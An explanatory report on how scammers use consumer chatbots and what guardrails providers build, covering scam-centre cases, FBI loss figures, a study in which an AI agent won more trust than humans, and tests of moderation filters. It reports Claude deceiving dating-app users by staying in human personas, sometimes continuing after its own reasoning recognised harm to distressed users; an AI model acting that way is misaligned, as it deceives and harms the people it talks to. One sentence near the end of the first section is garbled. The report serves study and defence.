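# Scams, bias and misinformation from AI chatbots, and the guardrails built in response

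## Misuse, malfunction and guardrails: the terms

A consumer chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language and that anyone can use through a website or phone app. Among the best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. Some people use these products to cheat others out of money or to mass-produce false and hateful material. The chatbots also give false or prejudiced answers to users who did not want them. The companies have built guardrails, a loose term that here covers any measure limiting what a chatbot product will do, from how developers train the model to closing a user's account. Testing whether abuse led to these guardrails requires specifying which harm and which guardrail one means.

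### How a chatbot works

A chatbot is built on a language model, a neural network that produces text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it when it makes mistakes. Over weeks or months, the network learns the patterns in this material. A model trained on enough 19th-century romantic poetry can write more of it, and the same is presumably true of fundraising appeals, including fraudulent ones. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. For instance, people rate its answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Much of a chatbot's politeness and much of its readiness to refuse some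 requests come from this stage.

A model is one part of the product people use. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The system also includes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the provider or an app developer gives the model before the user writes anything. Web search lets the software fetch pages and pass their text to the model, so an answer can be based on text that anyone could have published.

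People use the model through the provider's own app or through another company's. The other company connects through an API, the channel developers use to build a provider's model into their own software. A shop's customer-service bot, for example, may well be a rented model with the shop's own system prompt.

### Four sources of a harmful answer

If a chatbot falsely writes that people can vote by text message, the claim does the same damage whatever its origin, but it could have come about in four quite different ways.

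Misuse is the use of a chatbot by someone who intends a harm that the provider's rules forbid. For example, a user might request misinformation to post in a district where they want low turnout. Remedies for misuse target the user. The model can refuse, which means declining all or part of the request, and the provider can look for and ban people who keep asking.

Malfunction is harmful output that neither the user nor the provider wanted, such as a made-up answer to a sincere question about how to vote. It includes prejudiced answers as well as false ones. The remedy is not to ban the user but to train the model better, test it more, or send the question somewhere more reliable. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes an example of the last approach. Before the 2024 US election, the company worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, to find out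 when Claude might give outdated information. It then added a banner that pointed users with election questions to sources such as the voting site TurboVote. Providers need redirects like this because models will sometimes be wrong. Bengio and colleagues write that current techniques lower failure rates, but not as far as many high-stakes settings need.

In source contamination, a third party places false material on the web, and chatbots retrieve it or learn from it. The model may be working as its developers intended, accurately summarising a page that is false. The person who planted the material needs no account with the provider, so a ban can't stop them, and refusing the user's question only punishes the wrong person. Developers have to address the problem through their choice of sources, by filtering the training data and controlling which pages the search tool treats as reliable.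 *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, mentions advice on weighing search results of differing reliability as one kind of guidance the company may give the model.

Finally, the provider may have steered the model towards the claim, through training or the system prompt. Steering is ordinary in itself. Askell and Carlsmith, for example, ask Claude to keep its opinions on abortion and similar topics to itself by default, which is a mild political choice that one company has made for all its users. Steering becomes a problem when it produces something false or slanted. The usual guardrails don't help in that case, because the provider controls all of them. Correction has to come from outsiders who can read the provider's published instructions, test the model independently or make rules for the company.

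These categories overlap. A propagandist might use one chatbot to write false pages, and a second chatbot might retrieve them when a voter asks it an honest question. The result would look like a malfunction to the voter. Bengio and colleagues give a similar warning about their own division of AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks (those that arise from widespread use across society). Identifying the type of problem still matters, because a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question about elections is less useful to propagandists, but it also leaves voters without answers.

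### Where a guardrail can act

A provider can intervene at six points, and most products use several at once.

- Training: developers reward acceptable answers and penalise harmful ones until the model itself declines certain requests.
- System prompt: the provider writes standing instructions, which it can change without training the model again.
- Classifiers on input and output: separate programs label a user's message or the model's answer as allowed or forbidden, and the product can block or adjust the answer accordingly.
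- Product rules: the software around the model treats some topics in a fixed way, for example by redirecting questions about voting to another site.
- Account monitoring: automated tools and human investigators search for patterns that no single message would reveal.
- Bans: the provider closes the accounts of people who break its rules and tries to stop them from opening new ones.

Training is the only one of the six layers built into the model itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the provider's monitoring, and whoever runs it decides whether to add the other five layers. The effects of training are also easier to remove from such a model, and Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall the model after release. API access is an intermediate case, because the provider can still run classifiers and close accounts, but another company writes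 the system prompt and designs the product. A banner in Claude's own app, for example, would not appear in a shop's chatbot that runs on Claude.

### One letter through six layers

Much of the difficulty comes from dual-use requests, whose wording fits both an honest and a harmful purpose. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user might be planning a holiday show or building explosives. A model that can only help fully or refuse can therefore give dangerous help or turn down a harmless request. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed its training to reward the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. In the fireworks case, that means general guidance and a pointer to standards and manufacturers' data. This approach makes sense when the danger lies in the content of the answer.

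Misuse of a chatbot is not always visible in the text. A charity's fundraiser and a fraudster who has invented a charity might both request a warm letter asking an elderly person for a donation, and the two letters could match word for word. The harm depends on where the money goes, which the text doesn't show. Carrier Management (2025) reported that an email for a fake charity for the elderly, which Grok wrote at the request of Reuters reporters, "seemed innocent enough".

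Training alone cannot reliably keep fraudsters from getting this letter. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid refusing a reasonable request over highly unlikely harms or judging a request by its superficial features. They also rule out help for someone who has clearly displayed an intention to harm others. A model that follows both pieces of guidance writes the letter for anyone who simply asks and declines if the user reveals that the charity does not exist, which a careful fraudster will not do. Developers could train the model to decline all such letters, but it would then also turn away honest fundraisers. Declining harmless requests like theirs is called over-refusal.

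The system prompt can supply some context. If a company sells fundraising software to registered charities and its system prompt says so, the model has a reason to help freely, although it can't check this. In a general-purpose app, the system prompt might tell the model to ask which charity the letter is for, but the user can lie in reply.

Classifiers are in an even worse position, because neither a request for a fundraising letter nor the letter itself necessarily shows misuse. They need another signal, such as a request for two hundred versions from two hundred different senders. When a classifier detects a possible attempt to generate spam, Anthropic can immediately add instructions to the system prompt, and in a narrow set of cases it can block the response altogether.

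A product rule might require a chatbot to add a link to the official register of charities to every donation letter it writes. This would not harm honest users, but a fraudster would delete the link. A suspicious recipient who also has a chatbot could paste in the letter and ask whether it is a scam. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month.

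Account monitoring has a better chance than any of these because it covers more than the letter. A scammer may use the same account to write an appeal for a hospice on Monday, write one for an animal shelter under another name on Tuesday, and then translate the victims' replies. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for behaviour that breaks its rules only in aggregate. Even then, the decisive clue may come from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based network that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes, which OpenAI began to investigate after a lead from WhatsApp.

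The ban comes last, and the letters may have gone out by then. According to OpenAI, large scam centres very often respond to disruption by starting again with altered behaviour, and nothing prevents them from moving to an open-weight model. How much a ban hinders them depends on uplift, meaning how much more harm someone can do with AI than without it. Most of the scammers' exchanges with ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2025 were simple tasks such as translation. Losing the account makes little difference to a fraudster who already writes good letters in the victim's language, but it hinders one who doesn't speak the language much more, at least until they find another tool.

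### The limits of the record

Most documented cases of misuse come from the providers' own reports, since the providers have the conversation records. These reports are decent evidence that a type of misuse has happened, but they don't reliably show how often.

The companies choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, including scams and influence operations, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, so readers who judge the average scammer by them will overestimate how sophisticated scammers are. A company's own concerns can also affect the choice. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that generated posts against data centres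 and US technology policy. OpenAI tied one cluster to a network that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Most of the posts drew little or no visible engagement. OpenAI argues that the cases matter because they reveal the operators' intentions, which is a fair reason to publish, but the company was a target of one campaign and has a large stake in the debate over data centres.

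When the companies do publish totals, they leave out the figures needed to calculate rates. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It doesn't give the total number of accounts or break the figures down by fraud, misinformation, hate and other causes. The figures also include people who broke the terms of service or connected from an unsupported country. Overturned bans come to roughly a tenth of appeals, but that isn't an error rate, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal.

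OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than others use it for scams. Since people use it to identify scams millions of times a month, this seems to imply at least several hundred thousand fraudulent uses a month. The inference is rough because OpenAI does not define a use and can count only the fraud it recognises. The ratio also does not measure what share of all conversations is fraudulent.

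A provider also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages. The provider mostly cannot see what happens to the victims. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI could infer from the scammers' messages that they had dealt with perhaps hundreds of targets, some of whom had reportedly lost thousands of dollars. It could not verify the losses and does not know the total.

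Counts by outsiders don't fill the gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026)

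## Fraud with a chatbot as the scammer's assistant

In most of the chatbot fraud that providers have described, a human scammer chooses the targets, decides what story to tell them and collects the money. The chatbot translates messages, drafts replies, produces forged documents and keeps records. Victims don't deal with the chatbot themselves, and they usually can't tell whether the scammer has used one.

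### The ping, the zing and the sting

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides a scam into three stages. The ping is the first contact, such as a text message, a fake job offer or a reply to someone's post on social media. The zing is the attempt to stir up a strong emotion, such as attraction, excitement about a deal or alarm over an unpaid bill. In the sting, the scammer gets the target to hand over money. The stages can overlap. A stranger's text promising implausibly high pay for little work both makes contact and creates excitement.

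Scammers don't need AI for any of this, and OpenAI points out that 19th-century swindlers first contacted their victims by letter and telegram. The chatbot's role is clearest in a romance-baiting scam (also known as "pig butchering"). The fraudster builds a false intimate relationship and then asks for money, often as an investment. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes one group, apparently in Cambodia, whose main language seems to have been Chinese.

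For the ping, the group used ChatGPT to write short comments and posted them from accounts with pictures of young women. It typically replied to men who appeared to be over 40, many of them in medical jobs, and often chose posts about golf, some of them months or years old. Once a man responded, the scammers seem to have moved the conversation to private messages and then, often within a few days, to a more secure messaging app. ChatGPT translated their Chinese into Japanese or English and his replies into Chinese. Sometimes the scammers asked it to reply as a flirty young woman and gave it her biography, which included a job, hobbies and typically an interest in online investing. That interest prepared for the sting, in which the "woman" boasted of profits she had made on the advice of a relative in finance and offered to guide the man through the same investment. If he tried to withdraw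 his own "profits", the scammers made an excuse, such as that he had to pay a fee first.

Much of this effort failed. In some of the conversations that went through ChatGPT, the target called out the scam or told the scammer to go away, and some of the public comments got no response.

### Inside the scam centres

OpenAI investigated a scam network after a lead from WhatsApp and published the case in July 2026. The network was probably working in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that journalists have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. It ran four kinds of scam, which OpenAI says often overlapped. For example, a scammer might use a dating persona to win trust before bringing up an investment in cryptocurrencies or gold. Other users posed as representatives of gambling sites with bonuses to give away, or as police collecting fines for serious crimes.

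The network used ChatGPT to write and translate its WhatsApp and Telegram messages and to create social media posts for its personas. The scammers tried to stir emotion by promising "risk-free" returns, professing love, asking targets to keep the conversation secret and warning that bonuses were about to expire. They then told targets to deposit money to unlock a reward, pay an activation fee or settle the imaginary fine, and to send a screenshot of the transfer as proof. The scammers also generated images of passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and a cryptocurrency trading screen. These images may have mattered more than the wording, because a victim who saw a healthy account balance, also faked by the scammers, could take it as confirmation of the story.

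Some of the same accounts showed signs of forced labour. Users made recruitment ads for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that offered travel, room and board, and immigration papers. They kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and translated discussions of visa overstays. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI says it can't determine any particular person's circumstances, but the pattern matches other findings. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to organised criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficking victims as forced labour. The person typing into the chatbot may therefore be acting under threat, and the intent to defraud may be someone else's.

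In an operation that OpenAI named "False Witness", scammers offered to recover money that people had already lost to fraud. They used ChatGPT accounts, very likely based in Cambodia, to produce content for at least six fake law firms, some of which appeared in social media posts and online ads. OpenAI found no evidence that the firms held state bar licences, and some of their street addresses did not appear to exist. The scammers invented lawyers, sometimes using the same one at several firms, and impersonated real ones. One linked website posed as IC3, the office where an American victim might have reported the original fraud.

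The scammers falsely told targets that the firms worked under the supervision of the International Criminal Court and would charge nothing until the client had recovered everything. They then asked for money in advance, as a 15% "service fee", a deposit to activate an account or a charge for a consultation. They used ChatGPT to help forge attorney registration records and a New York State Bar Association membership card. They also used it for bogus confidentiality agreements, which discouraged victims from seeking help from people who might have recognised the scam, such as a relative or a bank clerk. Most often, they used it to translate messages to and from targets, sometimes asking for a reply in "American English" or in a lawyer's style.

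The FBI had warned the public about the fake firms in August 2025, about six months before OpenAI published its account. Recovery fraud is common even without chatbots. The FBI counted 10,516 complaints about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, although that sum may include what people lost in the original scam.

### A writing service for romance scammers

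A scammer doesn't need an account with a chatbot company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a bot on the messaging app Telegram that its operators marketed for romance scams. It gave users access to several companies' models and advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", for emotionally intelligent replies. Other models supplied images to improve the scammers' profiles. The service worked in several languages, for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea, and offered replies suited to different stages of the scam. In one exchange Anthropic reproduced, a user asked the bot to compliment a potential victim.

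The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, a large number for a specialised criminal tool. But the figure doesn't measure victims or successful scams, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the users chose Claude or how much money they made. The case does show that someone could package chatbot access as a product for fraudsters. This also puts the scammer one step further from the provider. If Anthropic closes the operator's account, every customer loses Claude at once, but the bot may still offer other models.

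Anthropic learned of the bot from an independent researcher, and OpenAI learned of the Poipet network from WhatsApp. Outsiders can see the advertisement or the message that reaches the target, while the provider may see only a request to write a compliment.

### What the chatbot added

Scammers often use chatbots for translation and clerical work. Jack Stubbs, who leads OpenAI's investigations into scams, said in Fox News's *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data* that "basic translation work" was the misuse the company most often saw from scammers. They paste in a victim's message, get a translation and ask for help with the reply. According to OpenAI, a scam centre that was probably in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to organise schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts. Some of its workers asked about the criminal penalties for running online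 scams.

A few operations were more inventive. One Cambodian group sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, inviting people to WhatsApp groups that seemed to belong to a real investment firm. People who joined found half a dozen members discussing their trades, including an "expert" and several investors of varying confidence. The scammers had made up the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. When WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers generated messages blaming a competitor for false reports. Even so, OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that all the scam operations it had banned that year used AI mainly to work faster and at larger scale, and most fitted it into existing methods.

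The chatbot still gave the scammers substantial help. A worker who speaks only Chinese can't court a Japanese doctor without help. Translation software could have done part of the job long before ChatGPT, but it would not have composed the next reply in the voice of a lawyer or a flirty young woman. A chatbot translates and composes in one step, and it removes the odd phrasing that might have warned the target. Citing the Telegram bot, Anthropic writes that AI can "dramatically lower barriers" to this sort of manipulation. The bot's features make that plausible, but they don't show how many more people fell for the scams.

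OpenAI judges that a scam's success depends significantly on the channel the scammer chooses and on whether the scammer targets particular people or everyone, however much AI is involved. In the dating scam "Date Bait", for instance, targeted social media ads appear to have driven much of the engagement. OpenAI admits that its evidence is too fragmentary to compare scams reliably, and it has an obvious interest in the view that its product wasn't the decisive factor. But the view makes sense, since a well-written message earns nothing if nobody sees it, and people ran profitable scams for centuries without writing well.

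But a chatbot can also help with the choice of channel, which OpenAI considers a very important part of a scam. A likely Nigerian operation asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media ads, and had it review proposed ads against a platform's published rules.

No provider has published a measure of uplift, such as a comparison of how much a team of scammers earned per worker before and after it started using a chatbot, or after it lost its accounts. Providers have the chat logs but don't know what the scammers earned. Until someone obtains both, the best-supported claim is only that chatbots make a familiar fraud cheaper to run in more languages, which could be worth a great deal of money to a centre with hundreds of targets.

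Using AI may also carry a risk for scammers. Some Cambodian scam groups asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, the long dashes that many people now see as a sign of machine-written text, evidently because they worried that targets would notice.

### Victims and losses

As in the Poipet case, the victim numbers and losses in the other reports on scam centres come from the scammers' own messages. OpenAI could not verify, for instance, whether individual victims of "False Witness" had lost thousands of dollars. Such figures can be too high, because a worker may exaggerate a success to please a supervisor, or too low, because they leave out victims whose conversations never passed through ChatGPT.

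The newest official US figures come from victims' complaints to the FBI in 2025. Of roughly a million complaints to IC3 that year, 22,364 referred to AI. Those complaints reported $893 million in losses, mostly from investment scams. The table compares losses in complaints that mention AI with all reported losses for a few types of crime. Business email compromise, one of those types, usually means posing as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money.

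| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses where the complaint mentions AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

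The shares for individual crimes are probably a little low because the FBI's breakdown by type of crime adds up to only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints and $799 million of the $893 million.

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when it contains a reference to artificial intelligence, so the losses under that label are not a measure of chatbot fraud. The label covers cloned voices of relatives in distress and fake videos of celebrities recommending an investment, neither of which requires a chatbot. Read literally, it would also cover a fund that merely boasted of trading with AI. The FBI has no separate category for text that a chatbot wrote or translated.

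However, the label doesn't cover the kind of fraud this section has described. A man who spent two months in love with a scammer posing as a golf enthusiast has no reason to mention AI in his complaint, because a good translation looks like ordinary writing. The $19 million romance figure is therefore a poor measure of how much romance fraud involves chatbots.

The FBI reports that losses in investment complaints with a reported AI connection were $632 million, while all investment scams cost over $8 billion. It writes that this demonstrates "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". That may well be true, but these figures don't show it, because the gap would look the same if most of the scammers had used no AI.

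The figures also don't show a trend. The FBI's three-year comparison for people aged 60 and over has AI figures only for 2025, because IC3 did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024. Total reported losses rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025, but the data don't show how much of that rise, if any, was due to chatbots.

### Using a chatbot to spot a scam

The same products can help the people whom scammers contact. Stubbs received a text from a Cambodian number promising easy money for "simple tasks" and asked ChatGPT whether it was a scam. According to *Event Recap* (Dreazen, 2025), ChatGPT pointed out the urgent language, suspicious links and requests for deposits, and explained how to stay safe. OpenAI says it saw ChatGPT help people correctly identify the scam in every scam operation covered by its October 2025 report.

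OpenAI gives little support for its estimate that such checks outnumber fraudulent uses by up to three to one. *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, an OpenAI newsletter that preceded the October report, attributes the estimate to Stubbs, along with a figure of around 15 million messages a month for "scam checks" worldwide. OpenAI gives no method for either number.

The unit also changes from one version to the next. The newsletter compares scammers' attempts to misuse ChatGPT with people who protect themselves. Dreazen's account compares attempts with "interactions", and the October report refers only to use. The choice of unit can reverse the result. Suppose that 300 people each check one suspicious text, while 100 scammers each translate 100 messages. The people checking texts outnumber the scammers by three to one, but the scammers' messages outnumber the checks by more than thirty to one. If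 OpenAI compared messages with messages, the 15 million checks would raise the implied number of fraudulent uses to at least five million a month.

The ratio also looks better each time OpenAI fails to recognise a scammer, and the company says that a meaningful share of abuse falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translations, that could be innocent. Outsiders can't tell how large this error is, because OpenAI measured its own product, chose the definitions and kept the data. The 15 million checks are easier to believe than the ratio, because counting people who ask about scams doesn't require identifying scammers.

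Even an accurate ratio would not compare the benefit with the harm. Many of the checks may concern crude messages that the person was about to delete anyway, while one successful romance scam can take someone's savings. Stubbs argues that an easy tool for checking suspicious messages will prevent far more harm than banning scammers can. This is possible, given how quickly scam centres return after a ban, but it depends on how often people ask before they pay and how often the answer is right, which examples of correct answers don't show. The most harmful error would be to reassure someone about a real scam, but calling a genuine bank alert fraudulent could also do damage. Colburn (2026), in *Do artificial intelligence detection apps really work on scam messages?*, recommends chatbots for this purpose but tells readers never to click a link in an unexpected message, whatever the chatbot says,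 and instead to open the company's official app or call a number printed on their card or bill.

The checks may also be reaching too few older people. In a September 2025 poll of 1,034 American adults, cited in OpenAI's newsletter, 36% had used AI to help spot a scam. Only 16% of the older respondents had, although they were more worried about scams than the rest. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion of the losses in the FBI's 2025 figures, more than any other age group. OpenAI now works with AARP, an American organisation for older people, on training that presents ChatGPT as a "second pair of eyes". About two thirds of the older people in the poll said they would be likely to use a free and simple tool for spotting scams. However, romance scammers who persuade victims to keep the relationship secret will presumably also discourage them from using such a tool.

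## Fraud in which the chatbot talks to the victim

In the scams described so far, a person decided what to send the victim, even when ChatGPT wrote the words. Some operators now leave that decision to the model. They write a system prompt that gives it a goal and tells it to pose as a person with a particular name and personality. They then connect it to an app or website through an API and let it reply to anyone who messages it. The victim may exchange hundreds of messages with the model before dealing with a human, or may never deal with one.

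This saves the operator wages. It also means that the provider's own model is used in the deception from the first message. The evidence so far suggests that this doesn't make the fraud easier to stop, at least for a filter that checks only the conversation.

### A receptionist for "Klub Romantis"

The operation OpenAI named "Date Bait" was only partly automated. The scammers, very likely in Cambodia, bought social media ads for a fake dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. They aimed the ads at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Each ad linked to a chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked the man to choose from a menu of types of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram with a promotional code and a tracking link.

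On Telegram, the receptionist was played partly by human workers using ChatGPT and partly by further automation. The conversation became more sexual, and the receptionist invited the man to join a dating platform, where a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulated fictitious clients on bonuses and prizes. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete paid "missions", such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. Each mission cost more than the one before. The scammers called the last and largest demand the "kill" and estimated its value for each target in their daily reports. In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an imaginary data error. (OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it is nearer $1,200.) Once a man had sent all he could, they blocked him.

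It makes economic sense for the scammers to have a chatbot answer clicks on their ads, because it can reply to everyone, including men who will never pay, for almost nothing. Getting a last payment out of a suspicious man takes more judgement, and the scammers left that job to people. OpenAI estimates that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, again based mainly on the scammers' own messages.

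### Twenty dating apps and 4,700 invented people

In a case that Anthropic calls GTG-15001, an app studio based in China used Claude to help build more than 20 dating apps for American users, and then to play many of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, an average of at most about 94 per user, or seven a day.

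The studio could make money for as long as a user stayed interested, because matching and messaging used up a quota that users bought coins to refill. It therefore didn't need to end with a dramatic request for money. A user might conclude only that dating apps are expensive and never learn of the deception. Anthropic doesn't say how much anyone spent.

About one profile in four belonged to a real person. The studio recruited these people by invitation and paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. They could do things that Claude couldn't, such as appear live on camera. This made the whole app more believable, because a user who had a real video call with one match had less reason to doubt the others. For some messages, these workers tapped one of three replies suggested by a smaller model from another company.

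The rest of the software supported the illusion by generating fake likes and profile visitors, playing pre-recorded "video" when no worker was free, and tracking which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot. The studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages.

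KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* mentions the case alongside a 38% rise in reported romance-scam losses in 2025. The studio probably accounts for few of the FBI complaints behind that figure, because people report a scam only if they know someone has cheated them.

### Why Claude stayed in character

Anthropic sampled the exchanges and found that Claude answered in persona in effectively all of them. The company said the main reason was that the system prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-play or companion product. Many people knowingly pay to chat with an invented character, and such a character is supposed to flirt, remember the user's day and have a past. The studio's version was a fraud because the studio had told users they would meet real people, but Claude did not see the advertising or the coins.

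This accounts for most of the exchanges, but perhaps not all. A companion app might tell its model to stay in character, but a flat ban on disclosure is more useful to someone whose customers don't know they are talking to a machine. The studio also tracked suspicious users, so some of them presumably asked. If a person asks sincerely and the model denies being a machine, the deception is visible in the text. But the model may struggle to recognize a sincere question, because a willing role-player might ask the same thing as part of the game.

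In a small number of the sampled cases, missing information about the app does not excuse Claude's response. Claude's reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer, identified the harm, but the answer continued in persona anyway. These cases included some exchanges where users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

### A week with two strangers

A scam operator gains little from automation if people don't warm to the chatbot. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do, after investigating romance-baiting scams. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities,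 survivor networks and field contacts, so the sample isn't random.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that they used ChatGPT in their daily work. None described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end, or even one in which it did all of the trust-building. The insiders said that the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than API access. But the work looked suitable for automation. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% handled first contact and trust-building, mostly by following scripts. The paper's abstract presents this as the share of scam labour in general, which a single division can't establish. Across all the insider accounts, senior specialists took over when it was time to extract the money.

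The researchers recruited 36 volunteers for the experiment, mainly from one university's community. Four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew for reasons such as lack of time, leaving 22. The researchers told them the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person from the university with six hours of training in scammers' tactics. The other was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for summaries. It broke its messages into short bursts, made small typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night. Both partners followed a seven-day plan drawn from scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

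In a questionnaire at the end, participants reported more trust in the AI (p = 0.007). If people trusted both kinds of partner equally, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about seven in every 1,000 such experiments. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and feelings of connection, and weaker for reliability (p = 0.076). Participants also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called the conversation "almost addictive".

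On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten of the 22 participants (46%) installed the AI's app, and about four (18%) installed the human's. A standard test for paired yes-or-no results would give a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many people installed both apps, so this is weaker evidence than the trust scores. The partners also used different pretexts and recommended different apps, a puzzle app from the human and a productivity app from the AI, and some participants may have preferred the productivity app.

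Installing an app is a reasonable stand-in for one step of the real fraud, because romance-baiting scammers persuade victims to install fake investment platforms, but it is a much poorer stand-in for a payment. A free app takes a minute to install, and volunteers in a university study could assume that nobody was trying to rob them. Gressel and colleagues say that the 46% figure does not predict financial loss. However, the AI in a real scam might not have to ask for money. If it only had to prepare the victim for a human specialist, trust would be the right thing to measure.

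Whether the AI would beat a real scammer is less clear. The human partners had neither months of practice nor a boss who punished missed quotas. The 15-minute minimum also kept participants talking when a real target might have left. On the other hand, a university group is probably more alert than the people scammers look for, and both models are now old.

When the researchers revealed that one of their partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which small oddities look obvious once you know the answer. But guessing would have been right only about half the time, so the conversations must have contained real clues. During the week, several participants had doubts, but nearly all of them dismissed them. One asked the partner if he was using AI to answer and believed him when he said he was typing between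 work projects.

### What the filters caught

The same paper tested three moderation tools that companies offer to developers. Sending real victims' conversations to outside services would have been unethical, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write the test dialogues. Each romance-baiting dialogue covered seven days of first contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues. The tools checked one message at a time, and a conversation counted as flagged if any message in it was flagged.

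| Type of dialogue (250 of each) | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Flagged by Moderation API (OpenAI) | Flagged by Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The abstract reports that the filters detected 0.0% of the romance-baiting dialogues, although the table shows that they flagged some. The researchers inspected the flagged dialogues and judged every flag to be a mistake. For instance, one tool had labelled a friendly remark about the other person's awkwardness as harassment.

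Llama Guard's result is the most informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams, which use threats and urgency, but no romance-baiting. OpenAI's and Google's tools missed the tax scams too, because they look for abusive language rather than fraud, so their failure isn't evidence that romance-baiting is especially hard to detect. The dialogues ended before anyone asked for money, so no tool could have caught that request. This is realistic if a human takes over at that point, but it makes the test harder than one on complete scams.

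### Can a filter that reads one conversation stop the fraud?

A natural response is that these tools read too little at once, and that a filter with access to the whole conversation would succeed. For that to stop the fraud, five things have to be true:

1. The filter sees the conversation between the false person and the victim.
2. A fraudulent conversation contains something that an honest one does not.
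3. This sign appears before the victim pays.
4. The filter recognises the sign without flagging too many honest conversations.
5. Blocking the conversation stops the fraud.

A provider can usually see the conversation when its model writes one side of it. It may no longer see the conversation once a human takes over, which in romance-baiting tends to happen just before money comes up. In "Date Bait", human workers pasted some of the later messages into ChatGPT for translation, but a provider can't count on scammers doing this.

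Reading more of the conversation helps detect fraud. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, built a detector that keeps a running summary of a chat and looks for signs such as inconsistent identity, secrecy or a move to another app. They ran it on 83 real conversations with romance fraudsters who had posed as, for example, army officers, doctors and oil workers. It flagged all 83, typically by the sixth message, in conversations with a median length of 469 messages. When it could check only single messages, the system found 7.1%. So a conversation can contain signs of fraud that message-by-message filters miss, and in this older style of romance fraud those signs appear well before any payment.

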